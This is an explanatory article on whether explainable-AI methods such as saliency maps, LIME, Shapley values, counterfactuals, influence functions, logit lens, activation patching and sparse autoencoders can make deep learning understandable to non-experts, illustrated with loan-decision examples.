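# Can explanation methods make deep learning understandable to non-experts?

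## What makes deep learning opaque, and what it means to understand it

Deep learning builds computer programs by adjusting very large sets of numbers until the program does its task well. Most current systems that recognise images, translate or write text work this way. Their builders often cannot say why a system produced a particular output, and the people who use the systems or are affected by their decisions usually know even less. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, try to change this. This goal is older than deep learning. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood, could report which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis, but a deep learning system has no such rules to report.

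### How a neural network computes

A deep learning system uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The first list encodes the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last encodes the output, such as a probability for each possible label. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative results with zero.

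Take one neuron in an imaginary network that scores loan applications, with income and existing debt both on a scale from 0 to 1:

output = max(0, 0.5 × income − 1.2 × debt + 0.3)

For an applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.9, the sum is −0.58, so the neuron outputs 0. Raising her income to 0.5 makes no difference, because the sum stays negative. If her income were still 0.4 but her debt were 0.3, the sum would be 0.14, and any extra income would raise the output. The weight on income is 0.5 in both cases, so even for a single neuron with two inputs, knowing the weight is not enough to tell how income affects this applicant's output.

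Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer and often dozens of layers. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A modest image classifier has millions of them, and the largest language models have up to trillions. Training sets their values by running examples through the network, measuring the error, shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeating. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that engineers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the numbers flowing through the network change with each input. The list of these numbers at one layer is called an activation. A language model, which writes by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, has one such list at each layer for each word position.

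Nothing in this process is hidden from someone who has the parameters. With enough patience, that person could reproduce the output by hand, but no step in the arithmetic would be labelled "debt" or "sarcasm". Examining individual neurons does not help much either, because in ordinary networks, according to OpenAI, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to perform many distinct functions. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) call this difficulty "foreign representation" in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*. In its milder form, a pattern spread over many neurons matches a human concept such as "tree", so people may be able to translate it. In its harder form, the pattern has no meaning for people. Patterns of this second kind were discovered through images altered just enough to make a network err.

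Writers disagree about how opaque deep learning is. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), argues that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a language model's output as it appears, and that it is far from obvious they could always do so afterwards. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further, describing any system based on neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle. The claim that they are all opaque in principle seems too strong, since OpenAI's researchers were able to trace how a small network with unusually few connections picks the right closing quotation mark in computer code. But it is hard to deny that the large models in everyday use are opaque in practice.

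### Where opacity comes from, and what an explanation can do about it

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it works, so opacity depends on the person as well as the system. Anyone would find a deep network harder to follow than a short list of hand-written rules, but someone who has never seen a program may not be able to follow the list either.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or public body conceals how its system works to protect its business, to stop people gaming the system, or to hide its own misconduct. The second is lack of technical training. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself, which make a system hard to understand even for experts with full access to it.

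Explanation methods mainly address the opacity that comes from scale and complexity, by picking out a few relevant facts from a calculation too large to take in. They do little against secrecy, because an organisation that withholds its model can also withhold the explanation, or choose a flattering one. Mann and colleagues list law, open-source software, reverse engineering and whistle-blowing as remedies for secrecy. An explanation can help readers who lack training if its makers fit it to them, but otherwise it is one more technical object they cannot follow. The alternatives are education and reliance on experts, which requires institutions that deserve trust.

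Mann and colleagues extend the list to eight sources of opacity, including missing tools, lack of time or computing power, knowledge that retired programmers took with them, and dependence on colleagues whose work one cannot judge. They propose asking first whether someone is concealing the system and, if not, whether it is also opaque to the relevant experts. If experts can follow it, the layperson probably lacks skill, knowledge or tools. Deep learning is opaque even to experts, so non-experts, people without training in machine learning, face both the system's complexity and their own lack of training. An explanation method can make the complexity more manageable for engineers without reducing the training needed to understand the system.

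### Two families of methods

Post-hoc explanations are accounts, produced after training, of a model's output or behaviour. Many post-hoc methods need no access to the inside of the network. They vary the input, record the output and summarise the relation. The summary may be a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Some methods compute these scores with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a shared gain. The summary may also be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Both kinds are short and can be presented as a picture or a sentence, which is why most attempts to explain AI to the public start with them.

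Model-opening methods read or change a network's internal states to find out how it computes. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, look for features and circuits, which are roughly the concepts a network represents and the pathways that connect them. This is more ambitious than summarising inputs and outputs, because a full account of the mechanism would leave less to assumption. In November 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that this work had so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that some language models write out before they answer, and that there was a long way to go from low-level detail to an explanation of complex behaviour. Specialists do this work, and what laypeople could learn from their findings is a separate question.

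### Who wants to understand

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) centres on the question "Explainable to whom?" A self-driving car's engineers and its passengers want different things from an explanation and bring different knowledge to it. There are at least five kinds of observer to distinguish.

A developer wants to know where a model fails and how to change it. A domain expert, such as a radiologist, a journalist or a bank's loan officer, can often judge whether a stated reason makes sense in their field, but is usually not an expert on the system itself. A person affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant, may never see the system. She has only her own case, but she knows its facts better than anyone at the bank. An ordinary chatbot user sees many outputs and can experiment. A member of the public may never use such systems but still has to form a view,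 as a voter or a patient, on where they should be used. One person can have several of these roles.

These differences affect how people interpret even simple numbers. Ehsan and colleagues (2021) cite fieldwork in which business analysts used a system's accuracy score to judge whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists considered which kinds of error lay behind the score. The paper also reported that most explanation tools then in use served AI engineers, and that developers tended to design explanations as if for people like themselves. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, still describe tests with users as rare compared with automatic scoring.

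### Understanding as a set of abilities

To test whether an explanation worked, researchers need a testable definition of understanding, and they often define it by what a person can do. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements for self-explaining systems, adopts such a definition, under which someone understands a thing if and only if they have one or several abilities related to understanding it. This is so broad that being able to read the word "refused" on a screen would count as understanding. The definition becomes useful once the ability is specified. For non-experts, five abilities matter most: predicting the output for a new input, naming the rule, spotting an error, knowing what would change the result, and contesting a decision.

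It is easy to have one without the other. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a neural network's score, and sends her a letter with two true statements: her existing debt of 9,000 lowered her score more than anything else, and she would have got the loan with 2,000 less debt.

She knows one change that would alter the result, and she can act on it if the bank keeps the same model and her other details stay the same. But she cannot predict the result for her brother, who owes more and earns more, because the letter describes the network's behaviour only for her case, and the effect of debt may depend on income. If she tells him that the bank refuses anyone who owes more than 7,000, she is stating a rule that the letter does not support.

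She may also notice an error in the data, such as the 9,000 including a credit card she closed last year. No developer could have spotted that, but she can do so without understanding the network, as long as she sees the figure that went in. The wrong figure gives her a ground for contesting the refusal, under whatever right to an explanation the law grants her. If the figure is correct, she is in a weaker position, because she can't see errors in what the network learned, such as a pattern reflecting years of prejudice in old lending records. Knowing that debt counted most doesn't tell her whether it should count so heavily, or whether her postcode, which counted less, stood in for her ethnicity.

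The loan officer, by contrast, can predict the network's decisions well after a thousand cases but is wrong about how it makes them. When a customer asks for the reason behind a decision, he says the system favours people who have banked there for years. The network has no input for how long someone has been a customer. His predictions work because long-standing customers in his town tend to earn more and owe less.

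*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) describes part of this contrast as one between enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something, and comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case. Each ranges from shallow to deep. The applicant's letter enables her to act, but her comprehension stays shallow.

No single ability should be treated as the whole of understanding, and a critic can object that abilities are only symptoms of it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that someone can replicate a process step by step without understanding it, as in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, where a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rulebook. A person can also understand something without being able to put it into words. These objections don't provide a better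 test, though, and a person who can do none of the five things has a weak claim to understand the system.

### Testing the person and testing the explanation

Of the five abilities, prediction is the easiest to score. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input, and the researcher compares the prediction with the model's actual output, even if that output is wrong. For example, if the model labels a fox as a dog, the correct prediction is "dog".

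Baer and colleagues ran such a test with 200 people. Participants predicted how a simulated AI would sort time series, shown as lines plotted over time, into two classes. Each line had a highlighted region, in the style of a feature attribution. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without, and the researchers measured understanding by the share of the second set that matched the AI's classifications. The researchers built both the data and the classifier so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, as they can with photographs of familiar things. As a result, the study did not use a trained neural network.

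Some participants, like the loan officer, predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. A high score in forward simulation is therefore evidence that someone can predict a model's decisions, but only weak evidence that they have the other abilities.

Demonstrated understanding is what people show by performance, such as predicting correctly on a task. Perceived understanding is how well they say they understand the system, and surveys measure it because asking is easy. In this experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If that holds more widely, asking users whether an explanation helped is least informative when the explanation is wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful. The analysis was exploratory, so the result may not generalize.

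Whether an explanation is wrong depends on the model, not the reader. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed; Baer and colleagues call it correctness, and other papers call it fidelity. Baer and colleagues could set it exactly, by making the highlight overlap 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent with the region that determined the class. With a trained network, the true region is generally unknown, so researchers estimate faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input and checking whether the output changes.

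An explanation method makes a system understandable to someone only if its explanations match the model and the person learns from them. Baer and colleagues, who state nearly the same two conditions, found a large literature on the first and very little controlled testing of the second.

Either link can fail on its own. If the bank's letter clearly gave debt as the reason but the network had relied on the postcode, the applicant could understand the letter fully and still be wrong about how the bank decided. If the bank instead sent her all the parameters and activations, the account would be exact but she would learn nothing from it. Improving one link can also weaken the other, because a shorter explanation is easier to understand but leaves more out. How much it can safely leave out depends on which ability the reader needs. One true sentence about debt may be enough for an applicant deciding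 whether to pay off 2,000, but an auditor looking for discrimination could do almost nothing with it.

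## Methods that explain a single output

The bank's letter combined two kinds of post-hoc explanation, a feature attribution and a counterfactual. Gradient saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and explanation by example all start from one input and one output, but they give different information, so two methods can explain the same refusal differently without either being wrong. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2013 and 2017 for image classifiers and small text classifiers, and now apply them to language models with some changes.

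### Gradient saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input where a small change would move the output most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps for an image classifier by computing the gradient of a class score, which is the rate at which the score for a class such as "dog" changes as each pixel gets brighter. Training uses backpropagation to calculate how the error would change with each parameter. Simonyan and colleagues held the parameters fixed and used the same procedure to calculate how the class score would change with each pixel, which took one backward pass through the network. They dropped the minus signs from these rates, kept the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result as a picture the same shape as the photograph.

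The user sees a map that is bright where the score is sensitive, often on the object itself. The network had learned from 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no marks showing where the objects were. The researchers could still use its maps to draw boxes around objects, and in a 2013 competition their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which had learned from marked locations.

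A saliency map is a set of slopes at one point, so a bright patch does not necessarily show where the network "looked". The map also does not show whether brighter or darker pixels would raise the score, or what a large change would do. Saliency can be misleading, as in the earlier loan example with a single neuron. For the applicant with a debt of 0.9, a slight change to either input leaves the output at 0. Both inputs therefore get a saliency of 0, although her debt is what keeps the output down. With debt at 0.3, income gets a saliency of 0.5 and debt gets 1.2.

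### LIME

Computing a gradient requires access to the network's parameters. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, only requires permission to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For a text classifier, the procedure is as follows:

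1. Split the text into pieces that a person recognises, such as words. (For a photograph, the pieces are patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make thousands of copies with randomly chosen pieces removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label.
4. Give each copy more weight the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model, which has one number per piece and adds them up, to the recorded probabilities, using only a handful of pieces.

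In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the altered copies, f(z) is the original model's probability, π(z) is the closeness of the copy to the original, and g may use at most K pieces. In 2016 an explanation based on 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

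LIME shows the user a short bar chart of words, or the few image patches that counted towards the label with the rest of the image greyed out. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, with "sneeze" and "headache" counting in favour and "no fatigue" against. LIME identifies which words or patches pushed the model towards this label, for inputs much like this one.

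LIME is most useful when one of the listed pieces is plainly absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a support vector machine, not a neural network, that sorted online forum posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The words LIME listed as most important included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. People can see that these words have nothing to do with religion without knowing any machine learning. The researchers also deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and LIME highlighted the snow.

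The explanation is harder to use when nothing in it looks absurd. Its weights hold only near the original input, and whoever runs LIME decides how near. Readers also have to remember that LIME compares the input with versions that have pieces removed, such as a text with a gap or a photograph with a grey patch. Some behaviour cannot appear in the explanation at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch accounts for that label because the tint covers the whole picture.

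### Shapley values

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) tried to make explanations less arbitrary. They considered explanations that, like LIME's, give each feature a score and add up the scores, and they set three conditions. The scores plus a starting value must equal the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. Only the Shapley values from game theory meet all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP and showed that LIME produces the same scores if it weights the altered copies of the input in a particular way.

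The calculation starts from a base value, the output to expect when none of the features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each moves the expected output. The order of revealing can matter, so each feature's score is its average effect over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of all the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

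Take two imaginary loan models that use only income and job history. For one applicant, they give these expected scores:

| What the bank knows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Job history only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In Model A, income adds 0.20 if the bank learns it first (from 0.30 to 0.50) and 0.40 if the bank already knows the job history (from 0.40 to 0.80), for an average of 0.30. Job history adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, for an average of 0.20. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 0.50. In Model B, income adds 0.30 and job history adds 0.20 in either order. The attributions are the same, so the applicant would see an identical chart from either model, which starts at 0.30, adds 0.30 for income and 0.20 for job history, and ends at 0.80.

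Now suppose the bank approves any score of at least 0.55, and a second applicant has the same income but leaves the job history blank. The bank scores the form by averaging over possible job histories, as in the table. Someone who has studied the chart adds 0.30 for income to the starting 0.30, gets 0.60 and predicts approval. That prediction is correct if the bank uses Model B, but Model A gives a score of 0.50, so the bank would refuse the applicant.

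The person read the chart correctly and the chart is accurate, but it doesn't show the interaction between the features. In Model A, income and job history separately add 0.20 and 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 arises only when both are known, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them. Model B has no interaction. So a person can correctly understand an exact attribution and still fail at forward simulation.

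SHAP could fairly be defended as a method for explaining one output, not for predicting others. But readers can easily take a plus sign on its chart to mean that a feature always adds the same amount, and the chart has no warning when that amount depends on the other features. A full table of outputs, with a row for each combination of features, would solve the problem for two features, but for 20 it would have more than a million rows.

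Readers of SHAP explanations need to understand the baseline as well as interaction. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the weight on income is positive, the same model counts an income of 40,000 in an applicant's favour when the average is 30,000 and against her when it is 50,000. To interpret "income: −0.10", she has to know whose average the bank used.

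She also needs some sense of probability, because the intermediate scores are averages over people whose other details vary. "Income: +0.30" is the effect of learning her income, not the effect of earning more. The usual shortcuts also treat the features as independent when filling in the unknown ones, so they can average over people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at the same firm.

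### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants to know what to do next may prefer a sentence such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed statements of this kind for people affected by automated decisions. The statements are meant to help the person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change. They argued that none of these purposes requires her to follow the model's internal logic.

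To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following quantity small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output is y′, and d measures the distance between the altered input and the real one, x. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. Measuring distance this way tends to leave most features unchanged, so the answer is short enough to give in a sentence.

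The same network can yield very different advice depending on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 had a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the closest values that gave an average prediction were a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range, and an exam score of 20.6. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

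The same experiment produced counterfactuals in which Black students would have had an average predicted score if their exam result had been higher and they had been white. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of altering the result.

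A counterfactual requires less background knowledge than an attribution because the reader doesn't need to understand baselines or expected scores. But, like the advice in the bank's letter, it assumes that the applicant's other details stay the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to increase his income might move to a better-paid job, but this resets his length of employment, and the lender could refuse him again. If he waits for a raise in his current job instead, both features improve, and he may need a smaller raise than the explanation specified.

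An applicant told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan also can't be sure that £50,000 would. People will assume that a higher income is at least as good, but a neural network may not treat it that way unless its builders made sure it does. The same refusal usually has several true counterfactuals, such as earning more, borrowing less or waiting six months. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set. Barocas and colleagues add that whoever picks the explanation gains power over the applicant, since a lender could choose one that serves its own interests.

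### Explanation by example

Some methods explain an output with examples instead of scores. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, distinguishes similar, typical and counterfactual examples. For a model that predicts house prices, similar examples could be nearby houses of about the same size and age, shown with their predictions. Typical examples have the same prediction as the case being explained, whether or not they resemble it. Counterfactual examples resemble it but have a different prediction. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds semi-factuals, the most distant cases that still get a similar prediction. A semi-factual might show a refused loan applicant that someone with twice her savings was refused too.

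An output can be explained by showing the most similar case from a collection, according to a chosen measure of distance. House buyers and doctors already compare cases, so the format requires almost no technical background. However, two houses may share a street, a size and a roof colour, and the reader has to guess which of these the model used. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that it is also hard to verify that the case shown is the nearest one unless the collection is available.

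Influence functions use examples to answer a question about training: how would this prediction change if the model had never seen a particular training example? Retraining the network without each example in turn would settle the matter, but at enormous cost. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics instead. For a training example z and a prediction on x, the influence score is

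∇L(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the model's error, and ∇L(z) describes how the error on the training example changes as the parameters change. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters, and ∇L(x) converts the resulting parameter shift into a change in the prediction. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removal should raise that confidence. The theory behind the estimate does not hold for deep networks, though Koh and Liang reported that the estimate could still give useful information about them.

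### What a developer can do that an applicant cannot

A developer who gets a strange explanation can run the method on a thousand more cases, try another baseline, or print the whole table for Models A and B. If she finds that a patient's ID number drives a diagnosis, a real kind of error that Ribeiro and colleagues mention, she can delete that column and retrain the model. She can also use influence scores to find a mislabelled training example and correct its label.

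The loan applicant has a single explanation of her own case and cannot query the model. The most influential training examples would be of little use to her, and the bank has good reason not to show them because they are other people's loan files.

Lack of training explains only part of this difference. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, online workers without machine-learning expertise marked misleading words in LIME's explanations of the religion classifier, and the classifier improved after the researchers retrained it without those words. The workers could interpret the explanations, but they relied on people who controlled the model to act on what they found, and applicants have no one to do this for them.

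Domain experts are somewhere in between. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a company that automates machine learning, describe what happens when engineers give decision-makers a ranked list of influential features. The decision-makers ask why one feature outranks another, how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, and whether the data are reliable in all conditions. The list doesn't contain the answers. The developer may be able to investigate further, but a clinician or road-safety manager usually has to ask the developer to do it.

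### Applying the methods to language models

A language model writes text instead of producing one number, as a loan model does, so there is no obvious quantity to attribute to the inputs. Much of the older research did not face this problem because it studied models that do not write long answers. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists representative studies of feature attribution from 2020 to 2023, all of which examined BERT or its close relatives. These models are also far smaller than current chatbots.

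One solution is to turn the answer back into a number. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. In the paper's example, the model reads a restaurant description and a customer's preferences and says whether it recommends the restaurant. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, the customer refuses raw meat, and the model correctly says no. The tool removes segments of the text, asks the model ten times for each altered version, and records how often the answer is "no". It then fits Shapley values to those proportions and colours each segment by its value.

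The result depends on how the user divides the text. With whole sentences as units, the two relevant sentences scored highest, but the user could not tell whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. After the user isolated phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases scored highly, and the tool's measure of faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.96. In a small trial, the four novices found the tool harder to use than the six participants with machine-learning experience did.

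Larger units also save computing time. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a prompt with 200 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Grouping them into 8 features reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

Longer answers cause a different problem, because a language model generates each word from the prompt and the words it has already written. An attribution for the last word of an answer may therefore give most of the credit to the model's own earlier words, when the user wanted to know which part of the prompt mattered. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls this confusion the self-attribution fallacy, and shows that the same method can produce different maps for the same prompt and answer, depending on which question the researcher sets. *Explaining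 the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that traces influence back to the prompt by linking each generated piece of text to the earlier pieces that contributed to it. A number in the prompt can then get credit for an answer that it affected only through an intermediate calculation.

Researchers disagree on how sound the theory behind Shapley values is. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) states that they have no well-founded theory for open-ended text, while *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends them as a reliable tool for explaining language models' predictions about financial text. Both can be right, because a prediction about a financial document gives the formula a definite quantity to divide among the words, while open-ended text has no such quantity until someone decides what to measure.

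Researchers have also applied influence functions to language models, where they might show which documents contributed to an answer. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards a text it has generated, and slightly away from it, and look for the training texts on which its error changes most. Such methods are hard to check, because the same fact may appear in many documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore uses invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the documents that state them.

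A chatbot user could easily mistake a list of influential documents for a list of references. A document can score highly because it shares the answer's style, or another feature that tends to occur with the one of interest. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly rule this out. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that influence scores in language models can also correspond weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the training examples.

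Unlike the loan applicant, the chatbot user can make her own counterfactuals by changing a word in the prompt and trying again. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, which is why Boyle and colleagues asked ten times. If she tries each version only once, she can't tell whether her edit or chance changed the answer.

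## Methods that look inside the network

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model will usually continue with "Austin". A feature attribution can show that "Dallas" mattered to this answer, and a user can confirm it by changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" and getting "Sacramento". Neither test shows whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the capital, or had memorised a similar sentence from its training data. To find out, researchers have to examine the computation inside the network.

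Almost all current language models are transformers, whose activations form a grid, with one activation for each token at each layer. Between layers, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each activation, and a block of neurons then processes the result. The model makes a prediction after every token of the prompt, but a chatbot's user sees only the predictions from the end of the prompt onward.

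Researchers can read a network's activations to learn what information they contain. To learn whether the network uses that information, they have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### The logit lens

At the last layer, a transformer turns an activation into words by computing

scores = W × h

where h is the activation and W is a table with one row of weights for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same W to an activation from an earlier layer. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe this as asking what the model would predict if it had to commit itself at that layer.

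The researcher sees a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the highest-scoring word. In an example from PatchLens, a browser tool that lets non-experts run the technique, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third in the cell for "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" at layer 20. Researchers learned from such grids that a model builds its prediction gradually. Early layers often give unrelated words, or words that fit the text only superficially, and later layers converge on the final answer. Seeing "Texas" in the middle layers for the Dallas prompt would suggest that the model had used the state to reach its answer, but it would not prove this, because a model can hold information that it never uses.

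The lens can also miss information that the model uses. Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, and its output step takes the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome". A middle layer produces (1, 2, 5). The lens shows "Rome" whatever the third number is. If a later layer responds to the 5 by adding 3 to the first number, the model answers "Paris". The 5 that decided the answer was already in the middle layer's activation, but the lens missed it because the output step does not use the third number.

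To interpret the grid, a reader has to know that each cell contains a guess at the next token. "France" beside "Tower" is a guess at the word after "Tower", not a description of the tower, and the cells in a row don't form a train of thought. It also helps to know that the model splits some words into several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, splits "Colosseum" into four, so some cells contain only fragments of words. Lincroft and colleagues found that the technique works best when the prompt has a single predictable next token, which most questions people ask chatbots do not have.

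### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what an activation contains. The example that Lincroft and colleagues give takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token the researcher overwrites its activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

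If the third run produces "Paris", the transplanted activation was enough to change the answer in this context. If it still produces "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts was probably somewhere else. In PatchLens, moving the layer-20 activation from "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Patching gives researchers causal evidence about particular places in the network. A counterfactual explanation also reruns the model after a change, but the change is to the input, so it can't show where in the calculation the change took effect.

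A successful patch is informative only when compared with patches at other layers and tokens. The model computes its answer only from the last token's activation at the last layer, so copying that activation into another run will always make the model answer "Paris", however it works inside. Researchers usually repeat the experiment across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts, and plot how the answer shifts.

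Even a full set of patches doesn't show what the activation represents. The activation from "Tower" might hold "Paris", "France" or everything the model associates with the Eiffel Tower, and any of these could plausibly change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A second pair of prompts, about who built each landmark, would help to distinguish these possibilities. A patch that changes nothing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the model keeps the same fact in two places, replacing one copy may not change the answer. Reading a patching result is therefore more like reading a report of a laboratory experiment than reading the bank's letter. The reader needs to know how the two prompts differ, where else the researchers tried patching, and what a change at each place would mean.

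### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers could more easily tell what an activation represents if they could break it into meaningful parts. Its individual numbers don't work well as parts, because each is the output of a neuron, and neurons have many unrelated functions. Researchers think this is because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. They call this superposition.

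A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, the direction of one feature. Each f is that feature's strength on the current input and is never negative, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than there are numbers in the activation, but nearly all the strengths should be zero at any one time. In its common form, training minimises

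‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the rewritten activation. The first part, the reconstruction term, is the squared difference between the original activation and the rewritten one. The second, the sparsity term, charges for every bit of strength used, and λ sets the price. Researchers keep every direction at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the charge by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

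Suppose an autoencoder must reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) from three imaginary features: "legal text" with direction (1, 0), "French" with direction (0, 1), and "dogs" with direction (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 1.2 on "legal text" and 1.6 on "French" reproduces the activation exactly, and so does a strength of 2 on "dogs" alone. The reconstruction term is zero in both cases, but the strengths add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so training favours "dogs". That is correct if the text is about a dog, but if it is a French contract, the autoencoder has misdescribed the activation despite reproducing it perfectly. Sparsity relies on the assumption that the model usually represents few things at once, and the formula includes no test of that assumption.

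Training gives each feature a strength and a direction but no name. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts in which it is most active and write down what those texts seem to have in common. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that in many cases the features found by these methods match concepts people recognise. This was an advance for researchers because it gave them units they could name.

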